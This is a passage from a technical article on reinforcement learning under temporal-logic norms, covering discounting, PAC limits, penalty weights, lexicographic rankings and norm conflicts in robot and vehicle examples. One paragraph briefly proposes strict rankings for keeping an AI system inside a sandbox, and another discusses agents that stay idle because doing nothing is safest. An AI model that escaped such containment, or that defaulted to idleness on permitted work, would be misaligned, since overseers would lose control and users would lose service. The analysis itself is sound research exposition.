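They tested this on a norm much like the hospital robot's. On a small grid, a robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. Each move had a 20 percent chance of slipping sideways. The automaton had 47 states, and the product had 940. After 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the robot had learned to go from the charger to the baby, then back to the charger if the baby was asleep or to the adult if it was awake.

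All these methods give the same score, or nearly the same score, to every policy that satisfies the norm with probability 1, so the robot has almost no reason to check every ten steps rather than every thousand. The formula □◇check doesn't distinguish between these policies either. Even a robot that checks at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies it, although no hospital would accept that schedule. The simple reward per check did favour frequent checks. A designer who cares about frequency has to write it into the norm.

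### Why discounted rewards cannot always work

The methods above all need a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that a designer can't avoid this by choosing a better reward machine if rewards are discounted, even for norms as simple as ◇return or □¬paint over infinite traces. There are states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward machine gives a wrong policy the highest score under some transition probabilities. In the proof, the right policy is certain to succeed, but so slowly that discounting removes almost all of its reward. The proof also covers rewards with unlimited memory.

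The result also applies to penalties. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 for entering the paint room amounts to only 0.0027 if the breach is 100 steps away, so a small immediate gain can outweigh it. (Whether later wrongs should count for less is a separate question.)

Average reward per step, taken over an infinite run, avoids the problem for ◇return and □¬paint. But for □◇b, Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine that reads only labels is correct in every environment, since an average always favours a frequent b over a rare one. They left open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula and without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The paper also shows that rewards without memory are not enough in general, and gives a learning algorithm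 that converges to an optimal policy. Convergence is guaranteed only with unlimited training, so it doesn't tell the designer when to stop.

### What no finite amount of experience can guarantee

A designer who must stop training at some point would want a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a number of steps that depends only on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for LTL they exist only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps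 is always enough to determine whether it is true.

| Norm | Formula | What a finite trace can prove | PAC guarantee in every environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| check now and at the next step | check ∧ ○check | compliance or violation | yes |
| never enter the paint room | □¬paint | violation only | no |
| return the tool sooner or later | ◇return | compliance only | no |
| keep checking forever | □◇check | neither | no |
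| leave the ward for good | ◇□¬ward | neither | no |

The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the hospital robot must connect to one of two docks, red or blue, before it can start its rounds. In the first environment, each attempt at the red dock has a small chance p of success, after which the robot does its rounds forever, and each attempt at the blue dock has the same chance of destroying the robot. In the second, the colours are reversed. Most attempts have no effect in either environment. The best policy in each environment always uses the safe dock and satisfies the norm with probability 1.

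Until an attempt has some effect, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Nor can it hedge. Whichever dock it is using when something finally happens is right in exactly one of the two environments, so the satisfaction probabilities of any policy in the two add up to 1. The chance that N attempts all have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the agent can do no better than guess. To keep the failure probability below δ, it needs

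N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 attempts if p is 1 in 100, 2,302 if p is 1 in 1,000, and about 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of attempts is enough for every case.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that is not finitary. They show that each one has a repeating trace whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. They use this trace to label the waiting period, so that satisfying the formula again depends on picking the right action. They also ran existing algorithms, including those of Hahn's and Bozkurt's groups, in such an environment, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The training needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

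Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for norms such as □¬paint and trace it to a lack of robustness. If staying at the bedside carries no risk, the robot satisfies □◇check with probability 1. If the risk is one in a million per step, the probability is 0. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for the same behaviour falls only from 10 to 9.99991. A small error in estimating the environment therefore barely changes a discounted score, but it can change the probability of satisfying a norm that never expires from 1 to 0.

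### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Knowing a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities is enough for a guarantee. If the designer can rule out probabilities between 0 and 1 in 1,000, then 2,302 attempts settle which dock is right at δ = 0.05. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a guarantee using such a limit. Fu and Topcu's algorithm requires knowing which transitions are possible, according to Alur and colleagues. In the example, that knowledge would identify the right dock immediately. Yang and colleagues add that the guarantee of Fu and Topcu's algorithm depends on how long the process takes to reach a steady state, which is also usually unknown.

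Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still report how good its policy is guaranteed to be after its training so far. Ashok and colleagues did this in 2019 for norms like ◇return, but the reported margin of error can be 100 percentage points, which makes the guarantee uninformative. Alur and colleagues note that learning from LTL works well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that the worst cases lack. But the proof relies on a rare and irreversible failure, and such failures also occur in hospitals and workshops.

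The designer can also replace the norm with a finitary one, such as "Check at least once in every ten steps, for a service life of 10,000 steps." PAC algorithms exist for finitary norms. This norm also prevents the gaps between checks from growing ever longer, and each breach occurs at a definite step, which the designer can penalize.

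## How does the agent weigh compliance against its task?

An agent with a normative restraining bolt maximises its task reward minus a penalty, called the norm weight, for each violation. Whether it complies depends on this weight, how much more task reward it could get by violating the norm, and how many violations that would take.

### The break-even weight

Let J(π) be the expected discounted task return of a policy π, and N(π) its expected discounted number of violations, so that a violation t steps from now counts as γᵗ. With norm weight r, the agent maximises

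J(π) − rN(π).

Suppose policy v violates the norm more often than policy c. The agent does better with c if J(c) − rN(c) is larger than J(v) − rN(v), which rearranges to

r > (J(v) − J(c)) / (N(v) − N(c)).

The right side is the break-even weight: the task return gained by violating, divided by the extra discounted violations.

At hour seven, the workshop robot must choose between returning the tool and doing the job, which earns 2 immediately but leads to one violation an hour later. Without discounting, the break-even weight on a violation is 2. With γ = 0.9, the later violation counts as only 0.9, so the break-even weight rises to 2/0.9 = 2.22. The fine of 10 is well above both.

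Below the break-even weight, the robot ends the day with more by taking the job and incurring the fine than by complying. Leaving discounting aside, a fine of 10 leads it to refuse every job worth less than 10 and take every job worth more, as it would if the workshop rented out the tool overnight for 10. Raising the fine above the value of the best available job stops the violations, but they would resume if a job worth more than the new fine appeared.

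Discounting shrinks distant penalties, so the break-even weight for the same gain of 2 rises to 3.39 if the penalty arrives five steps later and to 47.2 if it arrives 30 steps later.

Often the robot chooses between different risks of violating the norm, rather than between complying and violating. Suppose that on another day it can earn a reward of 1 per hour by using the borrowed tool at the workbench, but only at hours four and five, and that nothing else earns a reward. From hour four on, the trolley blocks one trip in ten. The robot has to be back in the tool store by hour seven. If it sets off at hour six, it has one try, which fails with probability 0.1. If it sets off at hour five, it has two tries, and the probability that both fail is 0.01. The table shows the undiscounted totals.

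| Plan | Task return | Probability of violation | Total for r = 10 | Total for r = 50 | Total for r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work two hours | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −3 | −18 |
| Work one hour | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Never borrow the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first hour of work earns 1 and adds 0.01 expected violations, so its break-even weight is 100. The second hour also earns 1 but adds 0.09, so its break-even weight is 11.1. The robot works two hours if r is below 11.1 and one hour if r is between 11.1 and 100. If r is above 100, it never borrows the tool.

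### Fixed weights, constraints and rankings

A designer doesn't have to set the balance with a weight. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare penalties of this kind with two alternatives. A constraint puts a limit on the risk and maximises task return within that limit. A lexicographic order minimises the risk first and uses task return only to choose among the policies that tie. In the workshop, the three lead to different behaviour:

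| Method | Setting | What the robot does | Task return | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | r = 50 | works one hour | 1 | 1% |
| Constraint | violation on at most 5% of days | works one hour on five days in nine, two hours on the other four | 1.44 | 5% |
| Lexicographic order | norm before task | never borrows the tool | 0 | 0% |

With a fixed weight, Q-learning converges to the policy with the best weighted total. That policy minimizes violations if the weight exceeds the break-even weight against every alternative, but the designer may not know those break-even weights. Nothing limits violations during training, because the agent normally discovers penalties by incurring them. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) point out in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* that even severe penalties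 provide no formal guarantee in the early stages.

The table shows two ways in which constraints behave differently from weights. Under a constraint, the best policy uses the whole allowance, because the robot gains nothing by being safer than the limit. The best policy also has to randomise. Working two hours every day would break the 5 percent limit and working one hour every day would leave most of it unused, so the robot mixes the two. No fixed weight singles out this mixture, because at r = 11.1 the two plans and all mixtures of them have the same total, and at any other weight one of the plans beats the mixture. Shakerinava and colleagues add that the best policy under a constraint can depend on where the process starts, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state.

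Constraints can, however, limit violations from the first training episode. Aksaray and colleagues do this for temporal-logic formulas with explicit time limits. Their product MDP includes the time left in the episode as well as the automaton state. For each state, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on the probability that the agent can still satisfy the formula in time. The agent explores freely while the bound stays above the required probability. When the next state's bound would fall below it, the algorithm picks an action that brings the agent closer to satisfying the formula.

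The designer doesn't need to know the exact transition probabilities for this, only which transitions are possible and which of them have at least a given probability. Suppose the designer knows that trips in the workshop succeed at least 70 percent of the time and requires the robot to return the tool with probability 0.9. If the robot works at hour four, it will have two tries left and will succeed with probability at least 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so it may work. If it also worked at hour five, it would have only one try left and the bound would fall to 0.7, so it has to set off then. If the designer had known that a single try actually succeeds with probability 0.9, the robot could have worked that hour too. The robot loses some task return because the designer's knowledge is imprecise, but it meets the required probability even on its first day.

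A lexicographic order gives no such guarantee about training. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a family of learning algorithms and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies, but this guarantee covers only the final policy. An advantage over constraints is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the agent can be. If the lowest achievable risk is 8 percent, no policy can meet a 5 percent limit, but a lexicographic order still leads to a policy with 8 percent risk.

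An agent that ranks compliance above its task chooses actions in two steps, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes for one such system. It first keeps the actions with the best estimated value for avoiding violations, then picks the one with the highest estimated task return. In practice, estimates that should be equal differ slightly, so the first step could eliminate good actions. Setting a threshold helps because the agent then keeps every action whose estimated value for avoiding violations is above it.

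Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, compared this method with fixed weights in a small version of Pac-Man. The norms forbade eating ghosts, although doing so would have increased the score. A theorem prover determined which actions broke the norms. Both methods led to the same optimal policy, whatever the size of the original penalty. The size doesn't affect the ranking because doubling every penalty does not change which action has the fewest violations.

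### How ordered restraining bolts find the weights

If weights and rankings can lead to the same policy, a designer could state a ranking and have an algorithm compute the weights. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour* (2021) did this for a single ethical objective. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues extended the approach to temporal norms with "ordered normative restraining bolts". The designer specifies what counts as a violation of each norm and ranks the norms by importance, without assigning any numbers.

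Each norm becomes a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for every violation and 0 otherwise. The task is one more objective, with a fixed weight of 1. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each objective and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. Because the Q-functions are separate, a norm can be suspended later without retraining from scratch.

Neufeld and colleagues first consider norms that never conflict. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well as possible on every norm at once. Their theorems state that

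- such a policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm
- it exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms.

Because violations are discounted, a policy that postpones a violation and then commits two can count as more compliant than one that commits a single violation now. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations 10 and 11 steps from now count as 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66.

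When norms conflict, the condition in the second theorem fails, and the ranking of the norms determines which policies remain. The first step keeps the policies with the fewest discounted violations of the highest-ranked norm, the second keeps those among them with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that at least one policy is always left, and they call such a policy a prioritised compliance policy.

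They find the weights with convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best total reward obtainable from there, and updates it repeatedly. The convex hull version stores a set of vectors for each state, each listing the task return and the violations of each norm under one policy. It discards any vector that no choice of weights would make the best.

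In the workshop, the three plans have the vectors (2, −0.1), (1, −0.01) and (0, 0). The algorithm keeps all three because each is the best for some weight. It would discard a plan to work for one hour and then wait until hour six, with vector (1, −0.1), because working for one hour and then setting off at once earns the same with less risk.

A linear program then finds the smallest weights for which the desired policy beats all the others:

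minimise r₁ + … + rₙ, subject to w · V(π\*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set.

Here w is the list of weights (r₁, …, rₙ, 1), V(π) is the vector for policy π in the same order, π\* is the policy that the ranking selects, and ε is a small positive margin. In general the inequalities must hold in every state, but if every episode begins in the same state, they only need to hold in that state.

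For the workshop, the ranking selects never borrowing. The inequalities are 0 ≥ 2 − 0.1r + ε and 0 ≥ 1 − 0.01r + ε. With ε = 0.01, the first requires r to be at least 20.1 and the second requires at least 101, so the smallest r that satisfies both is 101. Without the margin ε, it would be 100, and working one hour would tie with never borrowing.

The final theorem is that every policy optimal for the computed weights is a prioritised compliance policy. It therefore guarantees the ranking only once the agent has reached an optimal policy, and it doesn't limit violations before then. Value iteration also needs a model of the environment, because it uses the transition probabilities, but the Q-learning that follows doesn't.

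Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the travelling merchant. In the main case, the most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas, though every route crossed at least one. The algorithm computed a weight of 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for the ban on dangerous areas. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area to reach the market in time, but avoided the second even though the route through it offered more resources.

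Two further cases allow a comparison with the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues had found by trial and error in 2024:

| Norms in force | Norm | Computed minimum weight | Penalty set by hand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and unloading | stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 | 5 |
| Danger and unloading | unload if attacked there | 67.7 | 120 |
| Ban on wood | do not cut wood | 88.1 | 100 |

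The earlier penalties were thus slightly larger than necessary. The ban on dangerous areas needs a weight of 57.5 in one case but only 2.9 in another. The lower weight is probably enough because a merchant who has to give up its goods when bandits attack gains little from a dangerous route, so a small penalty keeps it away. The weight a norm needs therefore depends on the other norms in force, and a designer can't reuse it with a different set.

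The computation for the deadline and the ban on danger took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory, even though it covered only two norms on a small map. The other cases ran on a laptop with 16 GB. The designer needs to do this computation only once, before training, but it scales badly. In the worst case, the number of policies in the set is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of product states. The workshop has 120 product states with at least six actions in each, so this number has at least 94 digits. Restricting the computation to states that can occur helps, but Neufeld and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the computation would be infeasible for their version of Pac-Man.

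### Why the more important norm can have the smaller weight

A norm's weight only has to offset what the agent would otherwise gain by violating the norm, so it doesn't measure the norm's importance. The deadline ranks above the ban on danger but has a weight of 15.5, compared with 57.5 for the ban, because the task itself already rewards the merchant for going to the market.

A simplified version with invented numbers and no discounting shows how this works.

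| Route | Task return | Missed deadlines | Entries into danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short route to the market | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Rich route to the market | 95 | 0 | 2 |

The ranking selects the short route, which meets the deadline with as few entries into danger as possible. For the short route to beat the rich one, the weight for danger must exceed 95 − 45 = 50. If that weight is 51, the short route has a total of 45 − 51 = −6, so it beats staying at home if the weight for the deadline exceeds 6. The weight for the deadline can be this small because sales at the market offset most of the penalty for danger.

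In the actual environment, repeated violations probably lower the required weight further. Each step the merchant spends at home after sunset counts as a new violation, because the trigger and the deadline are both true at that step.

The example also shows why raising a weight as a precaution can be risky. If the designer leaves the deadline weight at 7 but raises the danger weight from 51 to 100, the short route falls to −55 while staying at home remains at −7. The merchant then stays at home and breaks the more important norm because the designer has strengthened the less important one.

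### Can a single reward express both the task and the norms?

In the ordered-bolts example, the agent receives one number per step, the weighted sum of task reward and penalties. Two theoretical results suggest that a single reward can't always express how to weigh compliance against the task.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can specify with a reward that depends only on states and actions. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no such reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where going north forever is as good as going east forever, but any change of direction is wrong.

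Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. The borrowed-tool example has the same structure if the designer also wants to rule out a pointless "return" by a robot that has borrowed nothing, so that the robot must either borrow and return or do neither. In the original MDP, as in the earlier calculation of fines, the two acceptable days have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable days have the highest possible total, the unacceptable days must have it as well. Even if the acceptable days can differ in value, they can't both be worth more than both unacceptable days, because the two pairs have the same sum.

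Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

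A reward on the product MDP solves the problem in both examples, since it can depend on whether the robot has borrowed the tool or which way it moved first. But Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining several reward functions only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. A lexicographic order doesn't, and neither does a constraint, apart from degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Adding memory doesn't remove this limitation, because the product is itself an ordinary MDP.

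This seems to contradict the theorem that computed weights enforce a ranking. The workshop shows why it doesn't. Compare two poor policies:

- **Productive:** borrow the tool, work one hour, and set off at hour five. The task return is 1 and the probability of violation is 0.01.
- **Idle:** on 95 percent of days, do the same but wait instead of working; on the rest, borrow nothing. The task return is 0 and the probability of violation is 0.0095.

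A lexicographic order ranks the idle policy above the productive one because its risk is slightly lower. With a weight of 1,000, the weighted sum ranks the productive policy higher, with a total of 1 − 10 = −9 against −9.5 for the idle one. A larger weight would reverse this, but an idle policy that borrowed the tool on 99.9 percent of days, or 99.9999 percent, could again make the difference in risk too small to matter. No weight matches the lexicographic order in every such comparison. But with any weight above 100, both methods choose the same best policy, which is never to borrow the tool.

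Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the whole ordering of policies, whereas ordered bolts only need it to make the top policy optimal. A finite MDP with discounted rewards has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any weights, so the designer has only finitely many policies to compare. With one norm, the designer can find the weight at which the top policy ties with each policy that has more violations, then choose any weight above the largest of these. For several ranked norms, Neufeld and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster. If the task has weight 1 and the norms, from least to most important, have weights b, b², b³ and so on, the weighted sum selects the lexicographic optimum whenever b is large enough. In the simplified merchant example, b = 51 works and gives weights of 51 and 2,601, although 51 and 7 would have been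 enough.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a reward can make any single deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, but they consider this too weak a standard. In complex environments, training rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. This is a fair caution against relying on the theorem about ordered bolts. But the lexicographic order may not rank imperfect policies any better. In the workshop, it ranks a robot that does no work above one that works every day because the idle robot's risk is 0.05 percentage points lower.

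The required weight also depends on the environment. If the trolley blocks one trip in a hundred instead of one in ten, two failed tries have a probability of 0.0001, and the weight has to exceed 10,000 rather than 100. The required weight grows without limit as blockages become rarer, so no single number works in every workshop. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task may have a reward function that works in each of several environments, but no single one that works in all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues also allow that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

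### The car that never leaves the garage

Even when weights can reproduce a strict ranking, the designer may not want the result. Neufeld and colleagues gave the standard example in 2026, a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can take its user to the destination or stay in the garage. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so a strict ranking keeps the car there, however small the risk and however urgent the trip. The workshop robot that never borrows the tool has the same problem. Making the trolley more reliable wouldn't change the robot's decision unless the risk fell to exactly zero.

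Shakerinava and colleagues trace this behaviour to one assumption of standard decision theory, continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be as good as B. For example, let A be arriving safely at work, B staying at home, and C a collision. Anyone who drives to work accepts a small chance of C for the sake of A. Under a strict ranking, any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such rankings suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. They suggest, for example, using a ranking to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. The ranking would do little harm there if the system could do its work without any risk of getting out.

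The merchant could likewise comply by doing its task, since both the deadline and the task required going to the market. The objection applies when the safest policy is to do nothing.

One remedy is to allow some slack. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib let the agent fall short of the best value for a higher objective by a fixed amount if this helps with a lower one. With a slack of 0.01 in the probability of violation, the workshop robot would work one hour. Neufeld and colleagues instead let a large improvement on a lower norm make up for a slight loss on a higher one. Both methods again require the designer to choose a number, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

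The designer could also rewrite the norm so that it covers only what the agent controls. The robot can be certain of obeying "Set off for the tool store by hour five", so a strict ranking would still let it work for an hour. Traffic law similarly sets speed limits and minimum distances in addition to penalising collisions. But under the rewritten norm, a late return caused by the trolley would no longer count as a violation, and by choosing hour five over hour six, the designer has already decided that a 1 percent risk is acceptable and a 10 percent risk is not.

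## What does the agent do when the norms cannot all be satisfied?

*Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) calls it a norm conflict when every policy has zero probability of satisfying all the agent's norms. An agent that maximises this probability can't rank its policies in a norm conflict, so a robot that breaks one minor norm for a single step scores the same as one that breaks every norm all day. An agent that is penalised for each violation can still minimise its total penalty.

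Under this definition, a single norm can cause a conflict. If a vacuum-cleaning robot has to keep all rooms clean at all times, the first crumb on the floor makes the norm impossible to satisfy, and the robot loses nothing by never cleaning again.

Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has a similar problem. If an agent has two obligations it can't meet together, the logic implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that the known repairs weaken principles that otherwise seem self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

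A designer could instead remove norms until the rest are consistent. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes methods for deciding which norms to keep, change or remove, and cites earlier work in which an agent has to drop a conflicting norm permanently. But many conflicts are temporary. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to get round a parked lorry should go back to its own side afterwards.

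### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent set a norm aside for a time. Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a positive weight w. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses "keep" or "suspend" for each norm. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the label as usual, at no cost. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had never happened, and the agent pays w. The violation cost of a run is

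W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …,

where Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the agent suspends at step t.

Freezing the automaton makes a temporary violation possible. If the automaton for "all rooms are always clean" read the label of a dirty step, it would enter a state from which it could never accept. If the robot instead suspends the norm for that step, it incurs one penalty, and the automaton can still accept the rest of the run. Kasenberg gives an equivalent description without automata, in which the violation cost is the norm's weight times the discounted size of the smallest set of steps that must be left out for the remaining run to satisfy the norm.

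The product MDP has the same kind of states as before, but each action now includes a choice to keep or suspend each norm. Each norm doubles the number of actions, so with four norms every ordinary action comes in 16 versions. An added state before the start lets the agent suspend norms for the first label too.

The algorithm solves this product in two passes. It first finds the accepting end components, the sets of states where the agent can stay forever while the automata accept, and uses value iteration to calculate the lowest expected violation cost inside each. It then runs value iteration on the other states, steering the agent away from those that can't lead to an accepting component. The actions that minimize violation cost inside a component may bypass a state that the automaton has to visit infinitely often. An occasional random action fixes this but slightly raises the violation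 cost. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for accepting components among the cost-minimizing actions alone, which worked in every domain they tried. The algorithm returns a set of permitted actions for each state, and a separate algorithm can choose among them to serve the agent's task.

The agent has to choose "keep" or "suspend" before it knows how the step will turn out. Suppose the robot keeps the cleaning norm and a person then spills something. Taken literally, the automaton would now be stuck. After each step, the agent therefore reconsiders all its past suspensions. It lists the product states that are consistent with what has actually happened, and for each one it calculates the cheapest sequence of suspensions that would have led there. It then continues from the state with the lowest value of

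C + γᵗ⁺¹V,

where C is the cost of that sequence and V is the lowest expected cost from there on. In the example, the robot treats the step with the spill as suspended, pays 1 for it and goes on cleaning.

### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner in a two-room home. Its norms, with weights in parentheses, are to keep all rooms clean (1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), not to get damaged (200), and not to injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). A person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 per step and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2 per step. Vacuuming drains the battery, and the discount factor is 0.99.

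| Scenario | Norms in force | Violation costs compared | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messes | cleaning | occasional suspension against permanent suspension with an empty battery | vacuums for as long as it can, then recharges |
| A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | cleaning, damage | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits, and vacuums any mess in the other room meanwhile |
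| Broken glass that damages the robot and injures anyone who enters | cleaning, damage, injury | ignore for one step: 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums up the glass |
| Broken glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | all four | warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

Waiting for the puddle to evaporate incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Ignoring the glass for one step incurs a penalty of 1 for the dirt plus 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000 for the risk of injury. In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

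Kasenberg reports that the agent's behaviour matched the researchers' intuitions about what was right. The scenarios show that the algorithm does what the weights imply, but they are weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the researchers chose both the weights and the scenarios and did not compare the results with other people's judgements.

### Should later violations count for less?

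The robot's decision to leave the glass depends on the discount factor. The two options cost the same when

4γ + 1/(1 − γ) = 200,

which happens at γ ≈ 0.995. Above that value, the robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage.

| Discount factor γ | Warn the person and leave the glass | Vacuum up the glass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 200 | leaves it |
| 0.99 | 103.96 | 200 | leaves it |
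| 0.995 | 203.98 | 200 | vacuums |
| 0.999 | 1,004 | 200 | vacuums |

Discounting limits the total penalty for a permanent violation. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for breaking a norm forever is only 100 times the penalty for breaking it for one step now. The weights for dirt, damage and injury increase by a factor of 200 at each level, so no amount of dirt can outweigh one immediate step of damage, and no amount of damage can outweigh one certain and immediate injury. Above γ = 0.995, the multiple exceeds 200 and both statements fail. A designer who reads the weights as "one step of damage is as bad as 200 steps of dirt" would expect the robot to remove glass that would otherwise lie there for years, but at γ = 0.99 the robot never removes it.

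Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future violations because the total penalty for a permanent violation would otherwise be infinite, and they concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. The discount is harmless if it only reflects the chance that the robot will stop being used. For example, if the household has a 1 percent chance of moving out at each step, the expected number of dirty steps is 100, which is also the total that γ = 0.99 gives for a permanent violation. But then γ should come from an estimate of how long the robot will be in use. It can't also represent the view that an injury next week matters less than one today, which few people would defend.

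The alternatives to discounting also have faults. With a fixed horizon of T steps and no discounting, leaving the glass incurs a total penalty of about T + 4, so the robot vacuums if T is above 196. The designer then has to choose T instead of γ. With the average penalty per step over an infinite run, the robot vacuums for any damage weight, because a single step of damage adds nothing to an infinite average. For the same reason, it would accept a single injury in exchange for a floor that stays slightly cleaner forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a hybrid may be needed but don't propose one.

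### Which steps to leave out, and how to count them

The idea of accepting a penalty to skip steps comes from research on robots and self-driving cars that have to reach a destination while following rules. *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (Tůmová, 2013) defines the "level of unsafety" of a route as the lowest total penalty for erasing steps so that the rest of the route satisfies a rule. To compute it, Tůmová adds a transition from each automaton state back to itself, with a penalty equal to the rule's weight, which has the same effect as suspension. Her routes are finite and the car's moves always succeed, so she needs no discounting and can find the best route with a shortest-path algorithm.

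Tůmová also combines weights with a ranking. She sorts the rules into ranked classes, adds up the penalties within each class, and compares the totals in lexicographic order. In her example, a car drives through a town of 240 cells. The rules about the pavement rank above those about the direction of traffic, and distance counts only between routes that tie on both. Driving against the traffic carries a penalty of 1 per step. Another rule, with a weight of 3, requires a car that has returned to the right lane to stay there for at least four steps, to discourage weaving between lanes.

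Suppose two obstacles block the right lane, with two free steps between them. If the car pulls in between them, both steps have to be erased, for a penalty of 6. Staying in the wrong lane carries a penalty of only 2, so the car passes both obstacles before pulling in, as Tůmová intended. But the penalty for pulling in between them rises with the time spent in the right lane, from 3 for one step to 9 for three, then falls to zero at four. The penalty is therefore highest for a car that almost complies, so the number of steps to erase does not always match how bad a violation seems.

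Tůmová also lets the designer decide, for each rule, whether to multiply the penalty for an erased step by the step's duration. The penalty for breaking "do not stay in the left lane" should grow the longer the car stays there, but the penalty for breaking "never enter the left lane" should not depend on how long each move takes. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, always multiply by duration, which suits the continuous movements of a real vehicle.

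For long-term tasks, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) instead assigns each formula a reward, which the robot receives only if it satisfies the whole formula. The total reward depends on which norms the robot keeps, but not on how long it breaks the others. At the first mess, the vacuum robot would forfeit its reward for cleaning, and it would gain nothing by cleaning afterwards.

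Recent work on vehicles also ranks the rules but measures violations differently. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) considers a car whose lane is blocked by a broken-down vehicle, so it cannot both stay in its lane and make progress. Formulas in signal temporal logic describe quantities such as speed and distance, and they can measure how far the car falls short of a requirement. The planner rounds these measurements and combines them into one number, with the more important rules in the higher binary digits. An ordinary optimiser can then find the best manoeuvre under the ranking.

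### When the agent has failed to do something

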